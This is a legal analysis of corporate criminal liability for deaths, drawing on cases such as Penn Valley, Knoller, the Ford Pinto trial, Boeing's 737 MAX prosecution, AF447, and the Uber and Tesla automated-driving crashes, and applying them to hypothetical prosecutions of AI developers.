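A jury convicted the company of involuntary manslaughter, reckless endangerment and two alcohol offences. The Superior Court of Pennsylvania affirmed the verdict in *Com. v. Penn Valley Resorts, Inc* (1985). The company argued that a corporation was not a "person" who could commit manslaughter, and that its board had never approved of what Clancy did. Judge Hester rejected both arguments. The company conceded that Clancy, as president, was a high managerial agent under section 307, and Hester held that Clancy's conduct on the job counted as the company's without the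 board's approval.

Hester added that serving alcohol to someone underage or visibly drunk might not be enough on its own. Clancy's case was different because of everything else he knew and did, particularly refusing to let anyone call the police and returning the keys.

*Penn Valley* is weaker authority on intervening acts. After Clancy left, Knapp wrestled the keys away from Frazer again and gave them back only under threat, when Frazer said he was looking for a gun. The company's lawyers complained that the trial judge had refused to instruct the jury on intervening causes, but they named no specific cause, so Hester dismissed the point without analysing Knapp's part in the death.

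The same court seems to have gone further in *Commonwealth v. McCloskey* (2003). A mother helped prepare for her daughter's beer party, where all the guests were under twenty-one. According to Quimbee's *Commonwealth v. McCloskey*, a drunk nineteen-year-old fled in his car when the police arrived, picked up three other teenagers and crashed, killing himself and two of them. The mother was guilty of involuntary manslaughter for all three deaths because, under the rule as stated in LexPlug's *Commonwealth v. McCloskey*, an adult who knowingly supplies alcohol in this way is a direct and substantial cause of a resulting death. *McCloskey* is closer than *Feinberg* to the death of a third party because the two passengers died from somebody else's drunk driving, though they had been at the party and had got into the car.

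### A senior manager's decision

An AI company would come closest to Penn Valley if a senior manager learned of a specific danger and personally chose to let it continue. The manager might read that a user had described plans for a shooting and overrule employees who wanted to call the police. Clancy's obstruction was so damaging because he stopped other people from preventing the death.

Clancy poured the drinks and watched Frazer stagger, so the same person knew of the danger and acted, as in Malone's case. Few executives will be that close to a death. An executive who approves an AI system usually sees a summary of test results, with no particular victim in view.

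The manager must also be senior enough to count as a high managerial agent. The Superior Court of Pennsylvania interpreted that term fairly broadly in *Commonwealth v. Pi Delta Psi, Inc* (2019). Members of a college fraternity's New York branch killed a freshman during an initiation ritual in the Pocono Mountains. No national officer attended, although the national president had taken part in an earlier event and helped conceal the cause of death. The court held the national corporation liable for what the branch's student officers did, as well as for the president's conduct. On that view, the head of a single product team at an AI company might be senior enough.

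Prosecutors had charged the fraternity with third-degree murder, but the jury convicted it of involuntary manslaughter and other offences. On appeal, the fraternity objected that the trial judge had excluded an expert who would have testified that its anti-hazing policy met the national standard for fraternities. The majority held that the testimony was irrelevant because the prosecution's case rested on crimes that the officers themselves had committed. Judge Colins dissented and would have ordered a new trial.

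Following industry practice, then, may not protect an AI company. But its case could differ from the fraternity's. If the alleged crime is the decision to release the system, what other developers do before a release is relevant to whether that decision was a gross deviation from reasonable conduct.

Section 307 of the Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes, *Liability of organizations and certain related persons* (2010), also gives prosecutors a route that does not depend on a senior manager's choice. A corporation is guilty if the offence consists of failing to perform a specific duty that the law imposes on corporations, and the employee mainly responsible for that duty is personally accountable for a reckless failure to perform it. If a legislature required AI companies to report dangerous users, an employee with that responsibility who recklessly failed to make a report could be guilty of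 whatever offence the statute attached to that failure. A homicide charge would still require proof of causation and the required state of mind.

### What a court can do to a company

The judge fined Penn Valley $10,000 for involuntary manslaughter and one dollar for each alcohol offence. Pi Delta Psi received a heavier sentence of $112,500 in fines and ten years' probation for all its convictions together. A large AI developer could easily afford either amount.

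The trial judge banned the fraternity from doing any business in Pennsylvania for ten years. The Superior Court struck out the ban because no statute authorised it and because it would punish a Pennsylvania branch that had nothing to do with the death. The court suggested that a judge could instead impose probation conditions like those BP accepted after the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig explosion, which included outside auditors and four years of monitoring. A Pennsylvania judge could probably order supervision of a convicted AI company's safety work, but could not expel the company from the state.

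### Thirty incidents and a death

Marjorie Knoller and her husband, Robert Noel, were lawyers in San Francisco. In 2000 they took in Bane and Hera, two large dogs of a breed used for fighting, through a breeding venture run by two prison inmates. The previous keeper told them that the dogs had killed her sheep and that Hera should be shot. A veterinarian wrote to Knoller that the dogs were untrained and would be "a liability in any household", and reminded her of a local boy who had recently lost an arm in a dog attack.

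Over the next nine months, the dogs got out of control or threatened people or other dogs about thirty times. Hera bit a neighbour. One of the dogs lunged at a pregnant woman's stomach, and both lunged at a six-year-old boy, stopping less than a foot away. Bane bit Noel's finger so badly that he needed surgery. The couple ignored neighbours and a trainer who recommended muzzles, a choke collar and training. Knoller admitted in a letter that she was not strong enough to handle Bane.

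On 26 January 2001 Knoller took Bane out unmuzzled. He attacked and killed Diane Whipple, who lived on the same floor, outside her flat. A jury convicted Knoller of second-degree murder and involuntary manslaughter. It also convicted Noel, who was not there, of the only two charges he faced, involuntary manslaughter and keeping a dangerous animal.

The trial judge, James Warren, ordered a new trial on the murder count. He thought murder required Knoller to know that her conduct had a high probability of killing someone, and he was not satisfied that she did. The Court of Appeal reversed, holding that awareness of a risk of serious injury was enough. In 2007, the Supreme Court of California rejected both tests in *The People v. Marjorie Knoller*. Justice Kennard wrote that implied malice requires a defendant to be aware of engaging in conduct that "endangers the life of another—no more, and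 no less".

| Court | What the defendant must have known |
|---|---|
| Trial judge in *Knoller* | Her conduct had a high probability of killing someone |
| Court of Appeal in *Knoller* | Her conduct risked serious injury |
| Supreme Court of California | Her conduct endangered another person's life |
| Supreme Court of Pennsylvania in *Peters* | There was an extremely high risk of death or serious injury |

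Kennard explained that Warren had confused the danger of the act with the defendant's awareness of it. Under California law the act must be dangerous to life. An older formula required a high probability of death, and Kennard treated the two as the same standard. But the defendant does not have to know that the probability is high. A developer that understood its system could kill people could not defend itself by showing that it had underestimated the odds.

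Pennsylvania's test requires a higher probability of harm than California's, but it covers the risk of serious injury, not only death. Warren had no doubt that Knoller and Noel knew somebody was going to be badly hurt. That knowledge was not enough for murder in California, but it might be in Pennsylvania if the risk they recognised was extremely high.

The Supreme Court of California sent Knoller's case back for a trial judge to reconsider her request for a new trial. It did not decide that she had acted with malice, although Just Security describes the ruling that way. A different trial judge, Charlotte Woolard, refused the request in August 2008 and sentenced Knoller to fifteen years to life, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Knoller v. Miller* (2014). The state appeal court affirmed the judgment in 2010. Prosecutors called it California's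 first murder conviction over a dog mauling, as Fox News reported in *Woman Whose Dogs Attacked Neighbor Gets 15 to Life*.

Warren had also objected that Noel was more to blame than his wife and yet faced no murder charge. Kennard answered that Knoller was the one who decided to take Bane through the building that day, knowing she could not control him. If prosecutors applied that reasoning to a company, the manager who ordered a dangerous release would be at greater risk of a murder charge than a colleague who knew just as much but took no part in the decision.

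### What an incident log proves

Knoller testified that she had no idea Bane would do anything so horrible. Judge Warren watched her testify and believed her. Working only from the transcript, Judge Woolard considered the same thirty incidents and found that Knoller "knew her conduct endangered life", according to Dog Bite Law's *Can the conviction of Knoller be reversed on appeal?*.

The incidents left room for disagreement because none had come close to killing a person. They left little doubt that Knoller expected trouble, but a judge had to give weight to the dead sheep, the veterinarian's letter and the size of the dogs to infer that she also recognised a danger to life.

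An AI developer's incident log would raise the same problem. If a medical chatbot has recommended thirty slightly wrong doses, the log proves that the developer knew the chatbot made mistakes. One report of a patient who almost died after following its advice is better evidence that the developer knew it could kill. A prosecutor would also have to show that somebody responsible read the report, since storing complaints in a database doesn't make anyone aware of them.

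AI companies publish a good deal about the worst their systems might do, and prosecutors could quote it. Just Security doubts that such general awareness would be enough. It suggests a developer would need to have received repeated, credible warnings of specific, imminent and serious harm, and then refused to adopt feasible safeguards. That standard seems right for most cases, though it may be too generous to developers when a single warning is detailed and alarming enough.

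### The comparison with dangerous animals

A dog is a better comparison for an autonomous AI system than a can of Sterno is, because a dog can act without human instruction. Nobody told Bane to attack, and Knoller could not have predicted the day or the victim. Even if Bane chose to attack, his choice did not count as another person's crime. A developer whose system killed someone without human instruction would probably fare no better by arguing that the system had made its own decision. The comparison does not hold when a user deliberately uses the system to kill, because the user's crime then comes between the developer's conduct and the death.

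Another difficulty is that a raw count of incidents means little without the number of uses and the severity of the harm. Thirty incidents in nine months is a terrible record for two dogs in one building, but an AI system with hundreds of millions of users could produce thirty in an afternoon and still be safer per use than whatever it replaced.

The attack on Whipple was also a much worse version of what Bane and Hera had been doing for months, whereas an AI system's next failure may not resemble its last. A log of users coaxing a model into giving instructions for explosives is not evidence that the developer knew the model would misread a chest X-ray. The developer may also have fixed the fault or replaced the model since the last incident. Prosecutors would then need evidence that the danger remained after the change and that the people in charge knew it did.

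Knoller had an obvious precaution available. A muzzle is cheap, people had told the couple to use one, and it would very probably have saved Whipple's life. A developer that left a proven safeguard switched off would be in much the same position. Where no safeguard is that reliable, the prosecutor has to argue that the developer should have kept the system off the market, and the developer can respond by pointing to the system's benefits.

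## Manufacturers on trial for design decisions: the Ford Pinto and the Boeing 737 MAX

Feinberg, Clancy and Knoller each dealt in person with the danger that killed someone, but hardly anyone at a car or aircraft company does. Hundreds of people share the work on a design, and the managers who approved it may have moved on by the time it kills anyone. In 1980 Indiana prosecutors tried the Ford Motor Company for reckless homicide over its Pinto and lost. Federal prosecutors charged Boeing after two crashes of its 737 MAX, but only with deceiving a regulator.

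### Three deaths in a Pinto

Ford put the Pinto's petrol tank behind the rear axle, with only nine or ten inches of crushable space between the axle and the bumper. A hard blow from behind could tear out the filler pipe or drive the tank onto bolts on the axle housing, which might puncture it. Either way, petrol could spill and catch fire.

On 10 August 1978, eighteen-year-old Judy Ulrich was driving a 1973 Pinto near Goshen, Indiana, with her sister Lyn and her cousin Donna. They had just bought petrol, and Judy slowed to check the cap, according to WRTV's *1980* (2020). A van hit the Pinto from behind, and the car burst into flames. All three girls died of burns. Ford had announced a recall in June, but the family did not receive a notice until early 1979.

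A grand jury in Elkhart County charged Ford with three counts of reckless homicide. The offence corresponds to reckless manslaughter under the Model Penal Code, though popular accounts sometimes call it murder. Ford got the trial moved to Winamac, a small town in another county, because of the publicity. The maximum fine for all three deaths was $30,000. According to the press reports collected in *Ford Pinto Trial 45 Years Later*, people in Winamac estimated that Ford was paying at least $27,000 a month to rent nine apartments.

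### Forty-one days

The jury did not directly decide whether Ford had been reckless in designing the car. Indiana's revised homicide law took effect on 1 July 1978, about five years after Ford built this Pinto. The US Constitution forbids punishing anyone under a criminal law that did not exist when they acted, so the prosecutor, Michael Cosentino, had to argue that Ford was reckless in failing to warn owners or repair their cars after that date.

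That left Cosentino forty-one days. *The Case of the Exploding Pinto* (2017) describes them as the time between the recall and the crash, but Ford had announced the recall in June, and forty-one days matches the period from 1 July to 10 August. Ford had already decided to fix the car by July, so Cosentino had to show that the company had been criminally slow in doing so.

Cosentino also lost much of his evidence. Judge Harold Staffeldt said in open court that he had probably admitted much evidence he should have excluded, which could have led an appeal court to overturn a conviction. The Christian Science Monitor's *Judge in Pinto crash case admits making key errors* reported that he then refused to admit several documents Cosentino considered crucial. Many of Ford's internal papers concerned the 1971 and 1972 Pintos, and Ford argued that they were irrelevant to a 1973 car.

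Ford blamed the van driver. Its lawyers also argued that the Pinto had stopped completely and that the van therefore hit it at about fifty miles an hour, fast enough to burst the tanks of other small cars too. If so, a better tank might not have saved the girls, and the prosecution would have failed on causation in fact.

After days of deliberation, the jury acquitted Ford. Some jurors later said they thought the company had been negligent, but not to the degree that Indiana's homicide law required.

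Just Security treats the case as a reference point for corporate recklessness and reads the acquittal as a sign that such prosecutions face a high bar. The acquittal is weaker evidence than that, because the jurors judged Ford's conduct during six weeks of a recall, without many of the important documents. They did not decide whether a company may knowingly sell a car with a dangerous tank to save money. The case did establish that a judge could allow a homicide charge against a manufacturer to go to trial. But the judge's decision does not bind other courts, since prosecutors cannot appeal an acquittal and no higher court reviewed the question. In Pennsylvania, *Penn Valley* is much better authority that a company can commit manslaughter.

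Ford had to contact owners and modify well over a million cars. An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can restrict it within hours, so forty-one days of inaction after deciding that the model was dangerous would be hard to excuse. But a developer that lets people download its model cannot recall the copies, so a prosecutor would have to challenge the release itself.

### Putting a price on deaths

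The Pinto is notorious mainly because of a 1973 memo in which two Ford employees compared the cost of preventing fuel leaks with the value of the lives and property that doing so would save.

| Item | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burns prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
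| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
| Cost of the change | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | $137.5 million |

On these figures the change was not worth making. Ford prepared the memo for federal regulators who were considering a rule on fuel leaks in rollovers. It was not a decision to let Pinto drivers burn, as many people have read it. The figures covered cars and light trucks from all manufacturers, and the value of a life came from the government's safety agency.

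A document like this can be used to argue for or against recklessness. The people who wrote it plainly knew that some people would die, so they could not claim ignorance of the general danger. But nobody can judge whether a risk is justified without comparing it with the cost of avoiding it. Regulators routinely make such comparisons, and a company that never made one might have been less careful.

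A narrower document would be far more damaging. Suppose an AI company's managers know that a particular fault has nearly killed users, and they write a memo comparing the revenue lost by a month's delay with the likely cost of lawsuits. The memo would show that they understood the danger and counted the victims' lives only as a legal expense.

Cost documents can also prove a motive without proving awareness of danger. Boeing had estimated that full simulator training for 737 MAX pilots would cost $243.6 million, and prosecutors based the company's fine on that estimate. The figure explains why someone at Boeing might lie to avoid the training, but it does not show that the person expected a crash.

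### How MCAS brought down two airliners

Boeing changed the size and position of the engines on the 737 MAX, which made the plane's nose pitch up in some conditions. It added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser near the tail. At first MCAS activated only during a sharp, high-speed turn that airline pilots never make with passengers aboard. Some time after June 2015, Boeing extended it to lower speeds, including those of take-off and landing, according to Judge Reed O'Connor's *Second Memorandum Opinion & Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2022).

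MCAS relied on one sensor to measure the angle of the wing to the oncoming air, although the plane carried two. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, the software pushed the nose down, and could do so again each time the pilots raised it. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed this way in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

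The pilots could have overridden MCAS with a pair of cutout switches. On an earlier flight of the same Lion Air plane, a third pilot who happened to be aboard helped the crew do this. But the training materials and manuals for the 737 MAX had not mentioned MCAS.

Pilot manuals omitted MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, because of a regulatory decision. A group within the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the minimum training for pilots moving to a new version of an aircraft. Boeing wanted nothing above Level B training, which a pilot can complete on a tablet in a few hours. Two of its chief technical pilots hid from the group that MCAS had been expanded to operate at low speeds. The group approved Level B and left MCAS out of its report, and airlines abroad followed the FAA's decision. Once the group had the full facts, it required simulator training.

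### Fraud instead of homicide

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. On the same day it filed a *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, in which Boeing admitted the facts and prosecutors promised to drop the charge if the company complied with its terms for three years. Boeing agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion. Of that, $1.77 billion went to airlines for their losses while the planes were grounded, $500 million went to the victims' families, and less than a tenth was a criminal penalty.

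The government acknowledged that it had not charged Boeing with "any form of federal negligent homicide". The families' lawyers complained in *Reply in Support of Motion of Naoise Connolly Ryan* (Burns and Cassell, 2022) that the agreement could also prevent such a charge in future. Jurisdiction would probably have been a problem for a homicide charge anyway, since the federal manslaughter statute mainly covers places such as federal land and American ships, and these planes were flown by foreign airlines and crashed abroad. Fraud was also much easier to prove, because prosecutors needed to show that Boeing's employees had conspired to deceive the FAA, but not that anyone had realised the deception might kill.

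The families still had to show that the lie had caused the deaths, because federal law gives victims' rights only to people whom a crime directly and proximately harmed. O'Connor ruled in their favour in October 2022. He found that honest disclosure would have led to better training, and that properly trained pilots could have landed both planes. The Lion Air plane also had a badly installed sensor, but he reasoned that a death can have several causes.

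Prosecutors had argued that the crashes were unforeseeable because Boeing's employees did not know how MCAS would behave at low speed. O'Connor replied that the employees needed only to recognise the general danger of misleading the FAA about training. He was ruling on causation under the civil standard of proof. In a homicide trial, the same evidence about what the employees did not know would be a serious defence to recklessness.

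### A case that never reached a jury

Prosecutors tried only one person, Mark Forkner, one of the two technical pilots, and a Fort Worth jury acquitted him of fraud in March 2022. O'Connor later noted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) that Forkner's main defence was that he was a scapegoat for the failures of Boeing's whole corporate culture.

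In its 2021 agreement with Boeing, the Justice Department maintained that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior management had not facilitated it. Naoise Connolly Ryan, whose husband died in the Ethiopian crash, told Michigan Public (2022) that nobody could believe two employees had gone rogue: "This came from the top down." By 2024 the department had moved towards her view. It decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper programme to prevent fraud, and it insisted that the company needed an independent monitor to repair its culture.

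Boeing agreed to plead guilty in July 2024, but O'Connor rejected the deal that December, partly because it would have let Boeing veto the government's choice of monitor. In May 2025 the Justice Department agreed not to prosecute. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing promised to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures, and that it could now choose its own compliance consultant.

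O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025 but made clear that he disliked doing so. He called the government's fear of losing at trial "unserious", because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession to every element of the crime. But he concluded that a judge may not refuse a dismissal merely because he thinks it is bad for the public.

The families appealed. In March 2026, three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately and that the court had no power to review the merits of the dismissal. In May, the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

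An AI developer that lied to a regulator about a safety test could face a similar prosecution. A fraud charge would suit a case where the lie is well documented but the link to a death is not. It would not apply to a developer that told the regulator the truth and released a lethal system anyway.

### The Paris verdict

A French court convicted two companies of homicide over the crash of Air France Flight 447, which fell into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing 228 people. Ice had disabled the Airbus A330's speed sensors, and the crew mishandled the problem and stalled the plane. French accident investigators concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, while prosecutors focused on poor training and the failure to follow up earlier trouble with the sensors.

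In 2023 a trial court acquitted Air France and Airbus. It found some acts of "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). The prosecutors had not supported a conviction at that trial, as Airbus pointed out in *AF447 Flight* (2026), but on appeal they asked for the maximum fine.

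On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter. Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* reports that the court held them "solely and entirely responsible" and called the accident a "foretold catastrophe". The court fined each company €225,000, which Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) equates to a few minutes of revenue. Both said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, and a lawyer for the families thought a third full trial was possible.

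The verdict is poor support for a prosecution in Pennsylvania because French involuntary manslaughter can rest on negligence, so the court did not need to find that any executive had understood the danger and accepted it. The Ford jurors who thought the company merely negligent might have convicted it under the French rule. The verdict is more useful on causation, because the judges held the companies responsible even though the crew's errors came between the companies' failures and the deaths.

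### When nobody has the whole picture

At Boeing, the employees who lied may not have been the ones who understood the danger. The two technical pilots knew that the MCAS software could activate at low speeds, but the government argued that they did not know how this would affect a real flight. Other employees told a different part of the FAA that MCAS had been expanded to low speeds, so they were not hiding it. An executive who approved the plane might have known little about either the software or the lie.

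One solution is to add the employees' knowledge together and attribute the total to the company. A federal appeal court approved this in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank failed to report the withdrawals as the law required. The trial judge told the jury that if different employees each knew part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all of it. The appeal court agreed because companies routinely divide knowledge among their staff.

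The argument is attractive because a company profits from having specialists and controls how they share information. If knowledge counts only when one person holds all of it, a large company is safer from prosecution than a small one that does the same thing, and its executives have a reason not to ask questions.

But recklessness requires conscious disregard of a danger, not just knowledge of the facts that reveal it. Suppose one engineer knows that a sensor often fails but believes that pilots have practised for it. A training manager knows that they haven't practised but believes there is a second sensor. Together they know enough to see that the plane is deadly, but neither has consciously disregarded that danger, because neither has seen it. Their combined knowledge shows what Boeing could have discovered, and failing to discover it is negligence. Even in *Bank of New England*, prosecutors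 had to prove separately that the bank broke the law wilfully.

In 1990, an English judge refused to combine the faults of several people into one guilty mind, and the homicide prosecution of a ferry company collapsed. The company's ferry, the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, had sailed from Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Parliament later created a separate offence of corporate manslaughter, which depends on how badly senior managers organised a company's activities.

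The English judge's answer seems right for recklessness, and Pennsylvania's section 307 supports it by focusing on the board and senior managers. But prosecutors do not need to find one person who knew everything. An executive who approves a product without reading the engineers' report of a possibly fatal fault is in no better legal position than one who avoids a test for fear of the result.

Boeing's position also changed after the first crash. The 737 MAX kept flying for another 132 days, during which the FAA learned that MCAS had activated on the Lion Air flight and issued an emergency directive. After that, anyone senior at Boeing who followed the investigation had reason to fear another crash. A homicide prosecutor would probably have focused on the 157 people who died in Ethiopia, much as Cosentino had to focus on Ford's last forty-one days. Boeing could have answered that the FAA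 also let the plane fly, but that defense is weakened by O'Connor's finding that Boeing's employees were still misleading the agency about what they had known.

AI companies divide knowledge in similar ways. One team may test a model for dangerous abilities while another studies how customers use it. A prosecutor has a much better chance of finding one person who knew about the risk and approved the release if the company's rules require the approving executive to read the full test results and sign for the remaining risk.

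## Automated driving: the Uber death in Tempe and the Tesla cases

On the night of 18 March 2018, a car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's self-driving division was testing the car on public streets with one employee, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat. Herzberg had no connection to Uber or its tests.

Two crashes in 2019 involved Autopilot, a Tesla system that steers the car and controls its speed while the driver supervises. Prosecutors won convictions against Vasquez and one of the Tesla drivers but did not charge Uber or Tesla. A civil jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over the other Tesla crash, most of it in punitive damages.

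### The last 5.6 seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed Herzberg's death from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 miles an hour. The software then relied mainly on lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to classify her.

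| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
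| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded the record of where she had been and treated her as a new object, even though she was walking steadily across the road. Uber's engineers had not programmed it to expect people to cross outside a marked crossing, as she did.

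About 1.2 seconds before impact, the software identified an emergency, then delayed braking for one second. The engineers had built in this delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert Vasquez when it began. After the delay, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. It was too late for that, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

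### The safeguards Uber removed

The car was a Volvo with factory-installed automatic emergency braking. Uber disabled this system whenever its own software was driving, because its radar and Volvo's used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated twenty versions of Herzberg's crossing. The factory system avoided hitting her in seventeen and slowed the car to under ten miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but a British research centre restaged the crash with a dummy and also found that the ordinary car stopped in time or slowed down a great deal.

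That left Vasquez as the last safeguard, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. She had been looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and she looked down again six seconds before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. It then cut this to one so that it could run more cars. A camera recorded the operator's face, but supervisors rarely watched the footage. They still caught eighteen operators breaking the ban on phones in the eleven months to February 2018, and they retrained nine and dismissed nine. Uber's automated driving division had no safety department or formal safety plan.

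The NTSB concluded that Vasquez's inattention was the probable cause and that Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed. It also attributed the crash partly to Arizona's lax oversight and to Herzberg's decision to cross there, probably while impaired by methamphetamine. Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable".

"Predictable" only means foreseeable, but there was also some evidence that people at Uber were aware of the danger. Operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing the road outside marked crossings, and Uber trained them for this with motorised dummies. Somebody at Uber therefore knew that the danger was common, and somebody knew that operators used their phones. But the NTSB's finding that Uber "did not adequately recognize" automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely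 fails, points to negligence.

Uber's incident record would not have helped a prosecutor much either. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in about eighteen months, but in 33 of them another vehicle had hit Uber's, and none involved hitting a pedestrian. Marjorie Knoller had much clearer warning of what her dogs might do.

### The decision not to charge Uber

The Maricopa County Attorney's Office, which covers Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. The Yavapai County Attorney replied on 4 March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Polk, 2019), but gave no reasons. She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat should have been able to see.

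Polk's conclusion is surprisingly broad. Arizona, unlike Pennsylvania, has a general offence of negligent homicide, so a prosecutor could have charged Uber without proving that anyone at the company was aware of the danger. Polk may have doubted that she could attribute the failures to the company. She may also have thought it unfair to call Uber's conduct a gross deviation from proper standards when Arizona had set hardly any standards for testing. She made her decision eight months before the NTSB published its report. The decision doesn't bind any other prosecutor, and her letter gave no reasons, so it is little help in predicting how a stronger case against a developer would fare.

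Maricopa County prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, as Newsday (2023) reported. Oddly, she admitted to a worse state of mind than the original charge required, recklessness rather than negligence, but to an offence that did not hold her responsible for a death.

*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article, asks whether anyone in Vasquez's position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. By the NTSB's figures, she did not need to. A better objection is that Uber expected one person to stay alert for a whole shift while the car did nearly everything. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, which must have made the next trip feel safe.

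Uber settled quickly with Herzberg's family, so no civil jury ever considered the company's part in her death.

### People v. Riad

On 29 December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad, a limousine driver, was using Autopilot when his Tesla Model S left a freeway in Gardena, a suburb of Los Angeles. The car ran a red light at 74 miles an hour and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez.

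California prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. According to Autobody News' *Tesla Driver in Fatal Model S Crash in CA Gets Probation*, this was believed to be the first American felony prosecution of a driver who had been using a system like Autopilot. Yet the charging documents did not mention Autopilot (Fortune, 2022). Someone who relies on Autopilot is still the driver, so prosecutors could treat the case like any other fatal crash at a red light.

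Riad pleaded no contest to both gross-negligence counts, accepting conviction without admitting guilt. He had faced more than seven years in prison. In June 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years' probation, whose conditions included 90 days of house arrest and 100 hours of community service, according to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision*. Fortune (2023) reported that he also had to pay $23,000 in restitution.

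California courts judge gross negligence by what a reasonable person would have realised, so Riad's conviction does not establish that he was aware of the danger. Lorena Ochoa, whose spouse died in the crash, thought both Riad and Tesla deserved harsher consequences, according to The Star's *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (2023).

### The Key Largo crash

George McGee was driving home from his office in Florida on 25 April 2019 with Autopilot on. The system limited his Model S to 45 miles an hour on that kind of road, but he overrode the speed control by pressing the accelerator and reached 62 while the car kept steering itself. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her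 boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

McGee told the emergency operator, "Oh my God, I wasn't looking." He later accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which gave him about eleven seconds at 62 miles an hour.

The case against Tesla depended on what its system did and what the company knew. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the pretrial evidence. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no warning and did not brake. Tesla wrote in its manual that the steering feature was for highways and other limited-access roads, but it let drivers activate the feature on rural roads like this one.

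McGee had also repeatedly misused Autopilot. In three months he had collected 23 "strikeouts", which Autopilot imposes on drivers who ignore its warnings to pay attention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla recorded all this but didn't significantly restrict him. Unless an employee read the data, however, it doesn't prove that anyone at Tesla knew about McGee in the way that Feinberg knew his customers.

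The NTSB's warnings are better evidence. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the Board recommended that Tesla confine the system to the conditions it was designed for. Judge Beth Bloom noted evidence that Tesla had the technology to do this but refused to use it. In June 2025, she ruled that a jury could find "reckless disregard of human life" and let the punitive damages claim go to trial.

That August the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. The law firm Hanson Bridgett reports that the jury awarded $59 million to Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million to Angulo. Tesla owed a third of that compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

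| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total compensation | $129 million |
| Tesla's share (33 per cent) | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
| Total owed by Tesla | $242.57 million |

Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer, according to Fortune (2025). Until then, it had usually settled such cases or had them dismissed before trial.

### Is a punitive award a finding of recklessness?

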